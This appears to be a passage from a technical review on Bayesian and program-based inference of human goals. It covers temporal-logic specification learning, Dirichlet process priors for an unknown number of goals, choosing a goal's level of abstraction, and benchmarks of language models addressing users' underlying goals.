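In their example, a robot on a grid starts with the rules that it should reach a charging tile and avoid lava. A person gives five demonstrations to teach it a further rule, that it must dry off before recharging if it has stepped in water. The method found this rule among 930 candidates. For the simpler task of recharging and avoiding lava, the researchers also learned a conventional reward function, which gives each situation a number. It worked on the original grid, but after they removed one charging tile, the route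 with the highest total reward went through the lava. This can happen because a sum of rewards lets other benefits outweigh a prohibition, which a logical formula does not allow.

This scoring rule doesn't penalise length and always favours the most restrictive formula that fits. A formula that permitted only the five demonstrated paths would score higher than the correct one, and is ruled out here only because the small grammar can't express it. Both methods also ignore effort, so a wandering path that satisfies a formula counts as much as a direct one. With a planner, the wasted steps would count as evidence against the goal.

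*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) later reduced the running time of the calculations from exponential to polynomial in the length of a demonstration. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, 2021) moved to a richer language by searching over finite automata, which are machines that read a trace one step at a time and accept or reject it. The method still relied on a small number of predefined facts. Fahim and colleagues allowed for faulty recordings by looking for the smallest formula that fits at least one plausible correction of each trace.

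People can also state the goal in words and have software translate it into logic. According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), language models have made this approach popular. A robot can then make a plan that is guaranteed to satisfy the formula, but *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) notes that the guarantee applies only to the translated formula. The robot will reliably do the wrong thing if the formula misstates what the person wants.

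### Programs that compute a goal or keep score

A formula that names particular objects may be useless in another room. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, a robot watches someone put a spatula and then a brush upright in a pot. The person meant "all the utensils, in size order", but "spatula, then brush" also fits the demonstration. The method represents the person's intent as a Python program that finds the utensils in a scene, sorts them by size and outputs a formula in a small subset of LTL. The same program produces a different formula when the utensils are different. In one-shot tests, the method's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of systems that used a vision-language model and a planner without this kind of inference.

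Programs can also measure degrees of success. For *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked people to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and invent a single-player game with a score. They collected 98 games and translated them by hand into a specialised programming language. Each program uses words such as "once", "until" and "then" to specify what the player has to do, and states how many points that earns. It may also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. An interpreter can run the program on a recording of someone playing and return a score.

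The games combined familiar parts in new ways. The five most common structures made up almost half of all occurrences in the programs, while half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. People also used common sense about objects. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody stacked balls. A grammar like the one for the kitchen does not capture this, because it chooses the action and the object independently.

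Davidson and colleagues therefore trained a fitness function, which scores how closely each program resembles a human game. The score is a weighted sum of 89 features, such as the size of the program, whether it contains redundant conditions and whether its parts refer to the same objects. To learn the weights, they replaced random parts of each human game's program and trained the function to score the originals above the damaged copies. A search guided by this function then produced 2,000 new games. Sampling from the grammar without the fitness function worked much worse.

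The researchers divided the new games into "matched" games, which had the same broad features as some human game, and "unmatched" games, which had combinations of features that no human game had. A hundred people rated both types and real human games without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, they rated unmatched games about 1.4 points less human-like than real ones. The difference for matched games was 0.2, which wasn't statistically significant, although the margin of error allows for a gap of about 0.7. The model thus imitates human games well when its games resemble its examples, and less well as they differ more, which matters for an observer whose principal may want something unusual.

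The fitness function ranks programs but doesn't give them probabilities, and the paper leaves its use in goal inference to future work. *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports a first test of inference. People invented 394 goals for a game in which the player launches a ball, and recorded several attempts at each. The game has only 36,000 possible shots, so a computer can score every shot under every goal and calculate how probable the recorded shots would be under each one. The method picked the right goal from sets of two to eight more often than chance. It used no prior over goals, and it still needed a list of candidates.

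### Programs that describe behaviour directly

Some behaviour follows a routine that an observer can predict without knowing the goal. For example, someone who waits for the green light before crossing the road does so whether they are going to work or to the dentist. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) infers such routines with a system called ROTE. A language model reads a record of someone's actions and writes many short Python programs that could have produced them. Each program takes what the person can see as input and outputs their next action.

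ROTE then weights the programs using Bayes' rule, with a prior that favours short ones. The likelihood gives probability 1 − ε to the action a program predicted and divides ε equally among the other actions. With six possible actions and ε at 0.1, the predicted action has probability 0.9 and each other action has probability 0.02, so a single mistake lowers a program's weight by a factor of 45 relative to a program that predicted correctly. To predict the next action, ROTE runs the most probable programs and averages their outputs by weight.

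Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid world where agents followed ten hand-written scripts, such as patrolling or collecting all the green blocks. They also asked ten people to act out the scripts and 25 others to predict what those people would do next. ROTE predicted both the scripted agents and the people more accurately than three alternatives: a network trained to imitate behaviour, a language model that guessed the next action directly, and a system that combined a language model with inverse planning. Its overall accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of the human predictors, but results varied by task. ROTE did better on repetitive patterns such as moving in an L-shape, while people did much better on tasks such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

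In a household simulator where the agents were language models, ROTE also outperformed the alternatives at predicting which of 19 high-level actions an agent would take next. Forcing the programs into a rigid set of states and transitions did not hurt predictions for scripted agents, but it made predictions significantly worse in the household simulator.

A goal specifies which outcomes count as success and leaves the actions to a planner, whereas a behaviour program specifies the actions. If someone blocks the corridor to the east door, a planner given the walker's goal finds another route, while a program that encodes only "step east" keeps predicting steps east. But a behaviour program can represent habits that efficient planning can't explain, such as always walking to the grocery through the park. The distinction isn't absolute, because a program can call a planner, as some of the ten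 scripts did.

The difference matters most to an assistant. If a robot only needs to keep out of someone's way, a program that predicts they will take the tea from the top shelf is enough. A robot helping that person also needs to know whether a box of tea from the lower shelf would do just as well, and it can't learn this from the prediction. Jha and colleagues tested only how well ROTE predicts actions, so their results don't show that it can recover goals.

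### How the prior depends on the language

A grammar gives probabilities to expressions, and several expressions can describe the same goal. In the kitchen grammar, "reach tea and reach cup" and "reach cup and reach tea" mean the same thing, and each has probability 0.00072. Together they have 0.00144, twice the prior of "reach tea then reach cup". Suppose the person reaches the tea first and either order would have been equally easy. This observation is twice as likely under the ordered goal, but the unordered goal has twice the prior, so the two goals end up equally probable. If a programmer merges the two "and" expressions into one and leaves its probability at 0.00072, the same evidence makes the ordered goal twice as probable as the unordered one.

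Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid this by defining a specification as the set of traces that satisfy it, so equivalent formulas count as one. But checking for equivalence can take a lot of computation. For LTL the problem is PSPACE-complete, and for Python programs no algorithm can decide it in every case. Two programs, such as "spatula, then brush" and "size order", may also agree in every scene the observer has seen and differ in the next.

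The choice of vocabulary can have a larger effect. Suppose the designer adds "make tea" to the kitchen grammar as an eleventh basic goal, equivalent to "reach tea then reach cup". Its prior becomes 0.6 / 11, or about 0.055, 76 times as high as before. If each day of observation doubles the odds in favour of a goal, it takes more than six days of evidence to make up for the lack of this basic goal. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) describe the same trade-off in specialised programming languages, which make programs within their domain short and rule out many others. They suggest that adults and young children may reason about other minds in different languages, and that a three-year-old's language may have no way to express a false belief.

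Jha and colleagues defend their preference for short programs with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, in which shorter programs have higher prior probability whatever the subject. In this theory, the choice of language matters little in the long run. A program in one general-purpose language can run in another with an interpreter, so the shortest programs for the same behaviour differ in length by at most the length of the interpreter. But an observer who hopes to help has often seen only a few actions, and with so little data that difference can decide which goal the observer infers. Ten extra bits lower the prior by a factor of 1,024.

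### Goals that don't fit, and small edits

Every language leaves some goals out. One of the priors Shah and colleagues used allowed only a single fixed order for all subtasks, so a task in which three places had a fixed order and two others could come at any time had zero prior probability, which no amount of evidence could raise. Even full LTL can't express "press the button an even number of times", although a finite automaton with two states can. A true-or-false formula also can't directly represent "run as fast as possible", which is a matter of degree.

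Vague goals are even harder to express. Davidson and colleagues say it isn't obvious how to write "I want to do well in school" as a program, and suggest using a distribution over several programs instead. They also left out six games that were unclear or underspecified and two that were too complex, so their 98 translations don't show that every game people invent fits the language. A hypothesis in ordinary English could cover such cases, but it would be harder to score.

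A small error in a formula can make it badly wrong in practice. Changing "eventually the stove is off" to "always the stove is off" forbids cooking. Moving a pair of brackets turns "(coffee or tea) then scone" into "coffee or (tea then scone)", which coffee alone satisfies. The 90% similarity that Shah and colleagues report does not show how serious the errors are, because their measure counts all clauses equally. A formula with nine of the ten correct clauses scores 0.9 even if the missing clause is the only prohibition.

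### Searching the space

The simplest search lists expressions from shortest to longest, as Velez-Ginorio and colleagues did. The kitchen grammar generates 10 expressions with one object, 200 with two, 8,000 with three and 400,000 with four. Those with up to three objects have 81% of the prior probability, and the 400,000 with four add only four percentage points. Listing works well for short goals but quickly becomes impractical as the true goal gets longer.

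Shah and colleagues used Markov chain Monte Carlo, which makes random changes to a formula and tends to keep those that raise its posterior probability. Drawing 10,000 samples took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. An earlier method that worked through formulas in order of length hadn't finished after 24 hours when they asked it for five clauses. Markov chain Monte Carlo can get stuck on a mediocre formula whose neighbours are all worse, because a small edit can turn a good formula into one that every demonstration violates.

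Logical relations between formulas can reduce the number that need scoring. If one formula implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the more restrictive one scores at least as well under the rule of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, so their algorithm can skip the other. It calculated the random-action probability for only 172 of the 930 candidates and finished in about 95 seconds. Fahim and colleagues use a constraint solver to find a formula of a given size that fits the examples.

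Davidson and colleagues needed variety as well as quality, so they used an evolutionary algorithm called MAP-Elites. It divides the space of programs into cells by features of the games and keeps one program per cell. At each step it changes a randomly chosen program and keeps the new version if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the program already there. This prevents one popular type of game from crowding out the rest, but the surviving programs aren't a sample from a posterior, so the number of programs of each type doesn't indicate how probable that type of goal is.

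ROTE and *Rational Inverse Reasoning* start from programs that a language model proposes after seeing the behaviour, so they never search most of the space of programs. ROTE can also replace improbable programs with new proposals as more actions arrive. This improved its early predictions when it started with only a few programs, but helped less as the initial set grew.

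## Priors for an unknown number of goals

Grammars and programs allow unlimited kinds of goal, but most methods that use them infer a single goal from all the observed behaviour. A month of recordings from a shared kitchen shows several people pursuing many goals, and nobody knows in advance how many. Not knowing the number of goals is a separate problem from having unlimited kinds of goal. Even if a map lists every address in town, nobody knows in advance how many of them will appear as destinations in a taxi company's records.

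If the observer fixes the number of goals too low, the method has to blend different goals into an average that fits nobody. Fixing it too high may split one goal into several. A Bayesian observer can instead place a prior over all the ways of dividing the behaviour into groups, with one goal per group and no limit on the number of groups.

### The Chinese restaurant process

The most common prior of this kind is the Chinese restaurant process, named after an imaginary restaurant with an unlimited number of tables. Customers arrive one at a time, and each either joins an occupied table or starts a new one. Here the customers are segments of behaviour and the tables are goals. For segment n,

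P(existing goal k) = nₖ / (n − 1 + α)

P(new goal) = α / (n − 1 + α)

where nₖ is the number of earlier segments with goal k, and α is a positive number called the concentration parameter. A higher α makes new goals more likely.

The first segment always starts a new goal. If α is 1, the second starts another with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3 and the tenth with probability 1/10. The expected number of goals in ten segments is therefore 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.9. It grows slowly after that, to 5.2 for 100 segments and 7.5 for 1,000. If α is 5, ten segments have 5.8 goals on average.

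The order of the segments does not affect the probability of a grouping, which depends only on the sizes of its groups. The process favours unequal sizes. With α at 1, putting one particular segment on its own and the other nine together is 70 times as probable as any particular division into two groups of five. The prior therefore suits a person with a few routine goals and some rare ones better than a person who divides their time evenly among their goals.

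The model draws a goal for each new table from a base distribution over possible goals. The restaurant process and the base distribution together make up a Dirichlet process. Adding a likelihood for the behaviour at each table gives a Dirichlet process mixture.

### Splitting one demonstration into subgoals

Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this prior to divide a demonstration into subgoals. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from behaviour, and most earlier methods fitted one function to the whole demonstration. Michini and How instead explained each part with a reward that is positive at one place and zero everywhere else.

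In this model, each customer is a single action. At every step, the agent picks a subgoal according to the restaurant process, drawing a place from the base distribution if the subgoal is new. It then picks an action with the noisy-rational formula.

The sampler starts with all the actions in one group and alternates between two steps. First, it redraws each group's subgoal, choosing a place with probability proportional to its base probability times the probability of the group's actions if the agent were heading there. Then it reassigns the actions one by one, drawing a group for each in proportion to the groups' weights. An existing group's weight is its count times the probability of the action under its subgoal. A new group's weight is α times the probability of the action under a freshly drawn subgoal. This is Gibbs sampling, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that redraws one unknown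 at a time while holding the others fixed.

Michini and How tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid where a simulated agent visited three places in turn. After 100 iterations, the most probable subgoals were the three correct places, although it was still uncertain which subgoal some ambiguous actions belonged to. In another test, the agent visited four places and ended where it had started. Their method found all four subgoals, while three methods that assumed a single reward function failed to converge. Their method needed about 15 seconds of planning at the start, compared with half a second for the others, but each iteration took 0.2 seconds rather than one to three.

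The restaurant process ignores where and when an action happened. Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling*, point out that this makes it hard to tell a stray step from a real change of intention. It also leads to poor predictions in places the demonstrator never visited, because the model can use only how often each subgoal has occurred and so gives the same probabilities everywhere.

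They replaced the prior with a distance-dependent version, in which customers choose other customers instead of tables. Each item links either to itself, with a fixed weight, or to another item, with a weight that falls with distance. Items connected by a chain of links share a subgoal. In the spatial model, the items are places, and the distance is the expected number of steps between them. In the temporal model, they are actions, and the distance is the time between them, so the agent tends to keep a subgoal for a while. If the weight halves every second, an action is 512 times as likely to link to an action one second away as to one ten seconds away.

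The sampler removes one link at a time and draws a replacement. When a new link would merge two groups, the sampler multiplies that link's weight by the probability of all their actions if the groups share a subgoal, divided by the probability if each has its own. One new link can move a whole block of actions, so this sampler explores possible groupings faster than one that moves single actions.

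For the main test on real data, Šošić and colleagues recorded eight sets of movements by guiding a robot arm by hand, and labelled the subgoals themselves. The temporal model's typical error in locating a subgoal was usually about one centimetre, the width of a grid square. On average, its error was more than 70% lower than that of Michini and How's method. The prior doesn't explain all of this improvement, because Šošić and colleagues also changed the likelihood. The original likelihood gave too much probability to subgoals in corners and along walls, which an agent has trouble leaving, so it keeps collecting the reward there.

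### Grouping people by what they want

*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) applies the restaurant process to whole recordings. Choi and Kim assume that each recording reflects one fixed reward function, but they do not assume that the number of different functions, or who made which recording, is known. Each reward function is a list of weights on features the researchers chose, such as colliding with another car. Under the base distribution, each weight is drawn independently, from a normal distribution in one version and a uniform one in the other.

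Their sampler uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes changes and accepts or rejects each one. For each recording, it proposes a group using the prior alone, and draws a new reward function if the group is new. It always accepts a proposal that makes the recording more probable. If the proposal makes the recording a fifth as probable, it accepts one time in five. The sampler then shifts each group's weights in the direction that raises their posterior probability, adds random noise, and accepts or rejects the result by a similar rule.

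In a driving simulation with three driving styles and three recordings of each, the method found 3.1 or 3.3 groups on average, depending on the base distribution. An earlier method that must be given a maximum number of groups found 2.2 on average when the maximum was three and 3.1 when it was six. Choi and Kim also collected three recordings from each of four players of a Mario game. One player was an expert, one mainly collected coins, one mainly killed enemies, and one avoided both and headed for the end of the level. The method found five groups. Choi and Kim count one mistake, a recording of the coin collector's that the method grouped with the expert's. But the method also split the enemy killer's three recordings into two groups, although the reward functions of both groups favoured killing enemies and avoiding coins.

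The same model also gives the prior probability that the next recording reflects a new reward function. After M recordings, this probability is α / (α + M). If α is 1, it is 1/13 after the twelve Mario recordings.

*Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* (2015) combines the two uses. Each table is a whole sequence of subgoals, so the model can represent an unlimited number of ways to reach the same destination.

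### Counting too many goals

An extra group like the one in the Mario test could be bad luck, but there is also a mathematical reason to expect extra groups. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (Miller and Harrison, 2013) studies data that all come from one normal distribution. As data accumulate, the posterior probability that there is only one group would approach one under a consistent method, but it goes to zero under a Dirichlet process mixture.

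Ten segments with α at 1 illustrate part of the explanation. The prior probability that all ten share a goal is 1/10. Setting one particular segment apart has a prior probability of only 1/90, but there are ten segments to choose from, which gives 1/9 in total. "One goal" and "one goal plus a single exception" are therefore about equally probable under the prior, as they are for any large number of segments. In Miller and Harrison's example, the data barely distinguish the two either, because giving one point its own group lowers the probability of the data by a factor of at most about 1.4, however many points there are. Exceptions made up of two points, three points and so on have about 1/2, 1/3 and so on of the prior probability of a single group. As the number of points grows, the sum of these fractions grows without limit, and the single group's share of the posterior shrinks to zero.

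Miller and Harrison later proved a more general theorem. According to *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022), its conditions hold for many common distributions, including the exponential family. It isn't obvious that they hold for a likelihood that depends on a planner. The theorem also assumes that the true number of groups is finite and fixed, but a person may keep acquiring new goals throughout the recording.

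The standard solution is to put a prior directly on the number of goals. The model first draws this number, then how common each goal is, and then the goals themselves. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) reports that the posterior of such a model converges to the true number if different mixtures always produce different data. Miller and Harrison add that the sampler is nearly the same as for a Dirichlet process, so the change takes little extra work. *Optimal Bayesian estimation of Gaussian mixtures with growing number of components* (2020) keeps the Dirichlet process and removes the inconsistency by making α depend on the amount of data.

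Some researchers ignore tiny groups. This often gives a better count, but Miller and Harrison object that doing this means abandoning the model without saying what replaces it. Ignoring tiny groups is also risky when inferring goals, because a goal that someone pursued only once, such as putting out a fire, forms a tiny group.

How much the problem matters depends on what the observer wants to know. *Analysis of the maximal posterior partition in the Dirichlet Process Gaussian Mixture* (2016) notes that the theorem concerns the number of groups, not the classification of the data. Dirichlet process mixtures can still estimate the overall distribution of the data correctly, because the extra groups can have very little weight. A robot that only predicts what people will do next may therefore lose little accuracy, but a researcher who reports that a patient has five distinct motives could be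 badly wrong about the number.

### Recent uses and replacements

Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) reuse Choi and Kim's prior in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*. On a 10-by-10 grid of coloured objects, their sampler sorted 20 recordings perfectly into two types of agent, one that liked red and one that liked blue, after 500 passes through the data. Tests that stopped after 300 passes ended with three or four groups at every value of α.

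With three types of agent, grouping accuracy fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One grid contained no blue objects, so the agents that liked blue could only avoid red and behaved much like another type. The paper reports that the sampler found three groups in every run, but it also describes a second grid where the sampler found three only briefly and kept merging two of them. Changing α didn't help, and no prior on the number of goals can separate two goals that lead to the same behaviour.

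Other recent methods avoid these priors, mainly because of the computation they require. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) noted that Michini and How's approach requires a lot of computation when there are many possible situations and the recordings are long. The samplers also go through a complete recording many times, so they are less suited to live observation than particle filters.

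In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) fix the number of goals and train a small network to infer from the history so far which goal is active at each step. They applied it to ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth with 127 locations and recovered three goals: finding water, returning home and exploring. They chose three partly because predictions of unseen behaviour improved little beyond that number, partly to match an earlier study, and partly because the task suggested two of the goals.

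*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) describes a system, CoMI-IRL, that estimates the number of goals from the data without a prior over goals. It first groups recordings of similar movements, then infers a reward function for each group. It recovered the correct groups exactly in three of five simulated robot tasks. In a fourth, where a robot arm had six built-in types of behaviour, it found twelve groups because it separated movements with the elbow up from those with the elbow down.

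Mone and colleagues consider the extra detail an advantage because it lets a user choose how the arm should move. It is a drawback for goal inference, because the arm's true reward depended only on the position of its tip. An observer who counted these groups as goals would infer twelve goals when there were only six.

### Where a new goal comes from

A Dirichlet process allows any number of goals, but each must come from the base distribution. Michini and How limit the base distribution to places the demonstrator visited, which also limits the number of planning problems to solve. If a recording stops before the demonstrator reaches the door, the door can't be one of the subgoals. Choi and Kim's base distribution covers infinitely many reward functions, but all of them are weighted sums of features chosen in advance. The eight features in the Mario test include coins, enemies and reaching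 the end of the level. The method would still assign a player who wanted to stand on the highest platform to a group, but that group's reward function would describe something else.

Suppose an observer has seen nine segments of behaviour in a kitchen, six aimed at the fridge and three at the sink, and α is 1. The prior probability of a new goal is 0.1. The person now takes a step towards the back door, which has probability 0.5 if they want to reach the door and 0.02 if they want the fridge or the sink. The posterior probability of a new goal depends on the base distribution:

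| Base distribution | Probability of a new goal |
|---|---|
| Only the back door | 0.74 |
| 100 equally likely places, including the back door | 0.12 |
| 100 equally likely places, without the back door | 0.10 |

In the last two rows, the other places explain the step no better than the fridge does. When the back door is missing, the step is no evidence of a new goal, and the observer will most likely conclude that the person is taking an odd route to the fridge.

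A grammar can serve as the base distribution, so that both the kinds of goal and the number of goals are unlimited. This makes the right goal harder to find, because these samplers draw new goals without using the observed behaviour. If the possible goals are 100 equally likely places, a sampler draws the back door once in 100 draws on average. With the kitchen grammar, it would draw "reach tea then reach cup" about once in 1,400.

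## Choosing the level of abstraction of a goal

A good base distribution can include the right goal and still leave the observer with several right answers. Suppose a builder in Block Words places T on a tower that reads A, K, E from top to bottom. The builder is stacking T on A, spelling "take" and winning the game, and each of these correctly describes the builder's goal.

The difference matters to an assistant when something goes wrong. Suppose the T block is stuck to the table. If the goal is to stack that block on A, the assistant can only try to prise it loose. If the goal is to spell "take", it can look for another T. If the goal is to win with any word, it can hand over a C or an L.

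### One action under several descriptions

In *Intention*, the philosopher Anscombe (1957) describes a man who moves his arm up and down to work a pump. The pump refills a house's water supply with poisoned water that will kill the people living there. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* explains that repeatedly asking "Why?" reveals an order among the descriptions of what he is doing. He is moving his arm because he is pumping water, and he is pumping because he is replenishing the supply. Anscombe argues that this is one action with a series of descriptions, each giving the intention behind the ones before it.

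A true description of what someone is doing may not name a goal. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) gives the example of someone typing, preparing a handout and unknowingly making the computer crash. The crash isn't a goal, because the typist would answer "Why are you doing that?" with "I didn't know I was". Knowing about an effect doesn't make it a goal either. Anscombe imagines that the man at the pump knows about the poison but says he didn't care and was only doing his job. That kind of answer doesn't make the poisoning intentional, although Anscombe also asks whether people can settle what they intend just by saying so.

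One goal can also require everything that another requires, and more. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese and may want that piece, any cheese, or only relief from hunger. The general problem is distinguishing a goal that requires n facts to be true from one that requires the same n facts and one more.

*DiscoverLLM* (2026) builds chains of increasingly general goals, in which anything that satisfies a specific version must also satisfy the more general ones. For example, "uses Python 3.9 with pandas library" becomes "uses Python with data analysis tools" and then "uses a programming language". An observer can be at least as confident that a user requires the general version as that they require the specific one. But satisfying the general version may not be enough, since a Fortran program also "uses a programming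 language" and may be useless to someone who needs Python.

### Why actions may not reveal the level

The argument that actions can't settle the level has four steps:

1. Observed actions change the odds between two goals only through the ratio of their likelihoods.
2. In inverse planning, the likelihood of an action depends only on how well it serves the goal compared with the other available actions.
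3. In the observed situation, the same actions serve the higher goal and the lower goal equally well.
4. The actions are therefore equally probable under both goals, and the odds stay where the prior put them.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 0.999 probability that the man at the pump is only doing his job and a 0.001 probability that he is trying to poison the household. Watching him pump for an hour changes neither number, but other evidence could. If someone replaces the poisoned water with clean water, an employee would keep pumping, while a poisoner would stop or fetch more poison. The observer might also learn that the man bought the poison, or hear him explain what he is doing.

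Step 1 follows from Bayes' rule, but the rule applies only when exactly one hypothesis is true, and nested goals can all be true. The numbers above avoid this problem because they are for two complete chains of goals, one that ends with a full tank and one that continues to the poisoning. The man is trying to fill the tank in both, so that goal has a probability of 1. An observer who picked the most probable goal in a chain would therefore never have a reason to pick a higher-level one.

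Step 2 can fail because people often plan in stages. Suppose someone has to post a letter and then go to a shop ten minutes' walk to the east. One letterbox is four minutes away on the route to the shop, and another is three minutes away to the west. A person who plans the whole trip uses the eastern box and walks for ten minutes. A person who treats posting the letter as a separate errand may go to the nearest box and walk for 16 minutes in total. This detour lengthens the trip but is the quickest way to post the letter, so it is evidence that posting the letter was a subgoal. *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action* treats such departures from rationality at the boundaries between subgoals as a strong cue to hierarchical structure.

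Step 3 fails more often, because a higher goal can usually be achieved by other means. Velez-Ginorio and colleagues' model used this to distinguish "A then C" from "A and C". Similarly, if the blocks can spell four words with equal effort, seeing "take" multiplies the odds that the goal was that specific word rather than "any word" by four, ignoring errors.

A choice is stronger evidence of a specific goal when the person passed over an easier alternative. Suppose there is only one alternative word, and β is 1 in the noisy-rational formula. If "take" needs two more actions than the alternative, a builder who would accept either word chooses "take" with probability 0.12, and seeing it favours the specific goal by a factor of 8.4. If "take" needs two fewer actions, the probability is 0.88 and the factor is only 1.1.

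This inference assumes that the builder knew about the easier word. If the observer thinks there is only a 50% chance that the builder knew, the probability of "take" under the general goal rises from 0.12 to 0.56, and the factor falls from 8.4 to 1.8. Similarly, someone who drives in a screw with a hammer may care about using the hammer or may not have thought of a screwdriver.

### Criteria for choosing a level

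Experimenters usually choose the level of abstraction for their participants. In the eight goal trials of *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), people saw someone's first action on a set of coloured blocks and rated which of two finished arrangements was the goal. Because both options were arrangements, the trials couldn't show whether people would have described the goal that way or more generally. An observer who isn't given options needs a criterion for choosing the level. Researchers and philosophers have suggested several, which can lead to different choices.

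One way to choose the level is to take the shortest goal that explains the behaviour. The result depends on how long the observer watches. "Put T on A" explains the last move of the game. "Spell take" explains the whole tower and is shorter than a list of three stackings. Over ten games with ten different words, "win" is shorter than a list of the words. The result also depends on the language in which the observer writes goals, as with "make tea" in the kitchen grammar.

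Another criterion is how well the goal predicts behaviour in new situations. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* suggests asking, for example, whether the mouse would chase a new piece of cheese that replaced the old one. In Block Words, the observer can wait for a round in which "take" needs four more actions than "song". If β is 1 and these are the only two words, a builder who would accept either would build "take" with probability 0.018. Seeing the builder make "take" again would therefore favour the specific goal by a factor of about 56.

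The best level for prediction can depend on what the observer wants to predict. "Win the game" predicts that the builder will switch words if the T is stuck, but it is little help in predicting which block comes next. "Spell take" predicts the next block but fails when the builder switches words. An observer can keep both, using the lower goal to predict the next move and the higher one to predict how the builder will respond to an obstacle. A test in one new situation also can't rule out every extra requirement, because two goals may predict the same behaviour there and different behaviour elsewhere.

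The observer could also use the level that people name unprompted. According to Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner's theory of action identification, people tend to describe what they are doing at a high level when it goes smoothly and at a lower level when it becomes difficult. A builder might say "I'm playing a game" until the tower wobbles, and then "I'm trying to get this block straight". The change shows where the builder's attention is, but it doesn't mean the builder has stopped wanting to win.

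People can also change their minds about what they are doing. In *The Emergence of Action*, Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1984) ran two experiments to test whether people sometimes come to understand an action differently partway through and then continue it with that new understanding. If they do, asking someone "Why are you doing that?" may give them a higher goal that they didn't have before. Their answer is then still evidence about what they will do next, but weaker evidence about why they began.

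### The costs of inferring too low or too high

An assistant can also choose the level at which its help is most useful and its mistakes least costly. Suppose a principal is kneading bread by hand, the dough keeps sticking, and adding flour hasn't solved the problem. The assistant could pass more flour, put the dough in a mixer, or suggest kneading with wet hands. The table gives the time each option would waste, in minutes:

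| What the assistant does | The principal only wants bread | The principal also wants to knead by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Passes more flour | 20 | 20 |
| Uses the mixer | 0 | 40 |
| Suggests wet hands | 5 | 5 |

An assistant that passes the flour has inferred too low-level a goal, because it treats adding flour as the goal and repeats a method that is failing. If the principal cares about kneading by hand, an assistant that uses the mixer has inferred too high-level a goal, because the principal then has to start again with new dough.

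Suppose the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that the principal only wants bread. Suggesting the mixer then wastes an average of 8 minutes (0.2 × 40), compared with 20 for the flour and 5 for wet hands. The mixer is best under the most probable goal, but it is the best choice overall only when that goal's probability is above 87.5%. Suggesting wet hands works reasonably well for either goal, so the assistant doesn't have to decide between them. Asking the principal might waste even less time.

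The 80% figure assumes that the principal already has a preference. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, distinguishes three situations in which a request leaves out a detail. The user may be happy with any reasonable choice, have a definite preference they haven't conveyed, or form a preference only on seeing the options. A principal who has never thought about the mixer could be in the last situation. In that case, the assistant can't infer the preference from earlier behaviour, but it can offer the mixer before using it.

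An assistant can also keep goals at several levels at once. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) represents what a person wants as a changing set of goals in ordinary language. In its example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", refines this to "vanilla cake for 12" and then adds "no dairy". The reward is the number of current goals that the assistant satisfies, so it depends on how the request is divided into goals. If the set contains all three goals, a basket of ingredients for a 12-person vanilla cake made with butter satisfies two of them, even if the shopper can't use it.

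### Assistants that answer the wrong level of request

Recent studies have found that language models infer goals at both too low and too high a level of abstraction. *XYBench* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found the first error, using 8,115 requests for help with an unsuitable method. For example, a user asks how to extract data from an XML file with regular expressions, which match patterns in text, when a program designed to read XML would work better. A good answer addresses the underlying problem and explains why the user's method is a poor choice.

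On Stack Overflow programming questions, five models mentioned a solution to the underlying problem about as often as people did (59–71% of answers, compared with 67%). But they made it the main point of only 35–41% of their answers, compared with 52–55% for people. The gap was larger on 102 hand-collected everyday questions, at 29–36% for the models and 82% for people.

Inferring the higher goal was only part of the difficulty. When the researchers told the models the user's higher goal, the models focused on it up to twice as often, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro matched people, and only on Stack Overflow and its sister sites. Given a choice between two answers to the Stack Overflow questions, the models picked the one that addressed the underlying problem 71–84% of the time.

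The comparison favours people somewhat. The researchers found the Stack Overflow questions by searching for threads in which someone had pointed out this kind of mistake, and they used the human answers to work out what the user really wanted. They also removed questions for which a literal answer was more helpful, so an assistant that always looked for a higher goal would never lose marks for doing so. *XYEval* (2026) includes an instruction that encourages agents to do this, telling them to identify the user's "true underlying goal" and question the user's suggestions.

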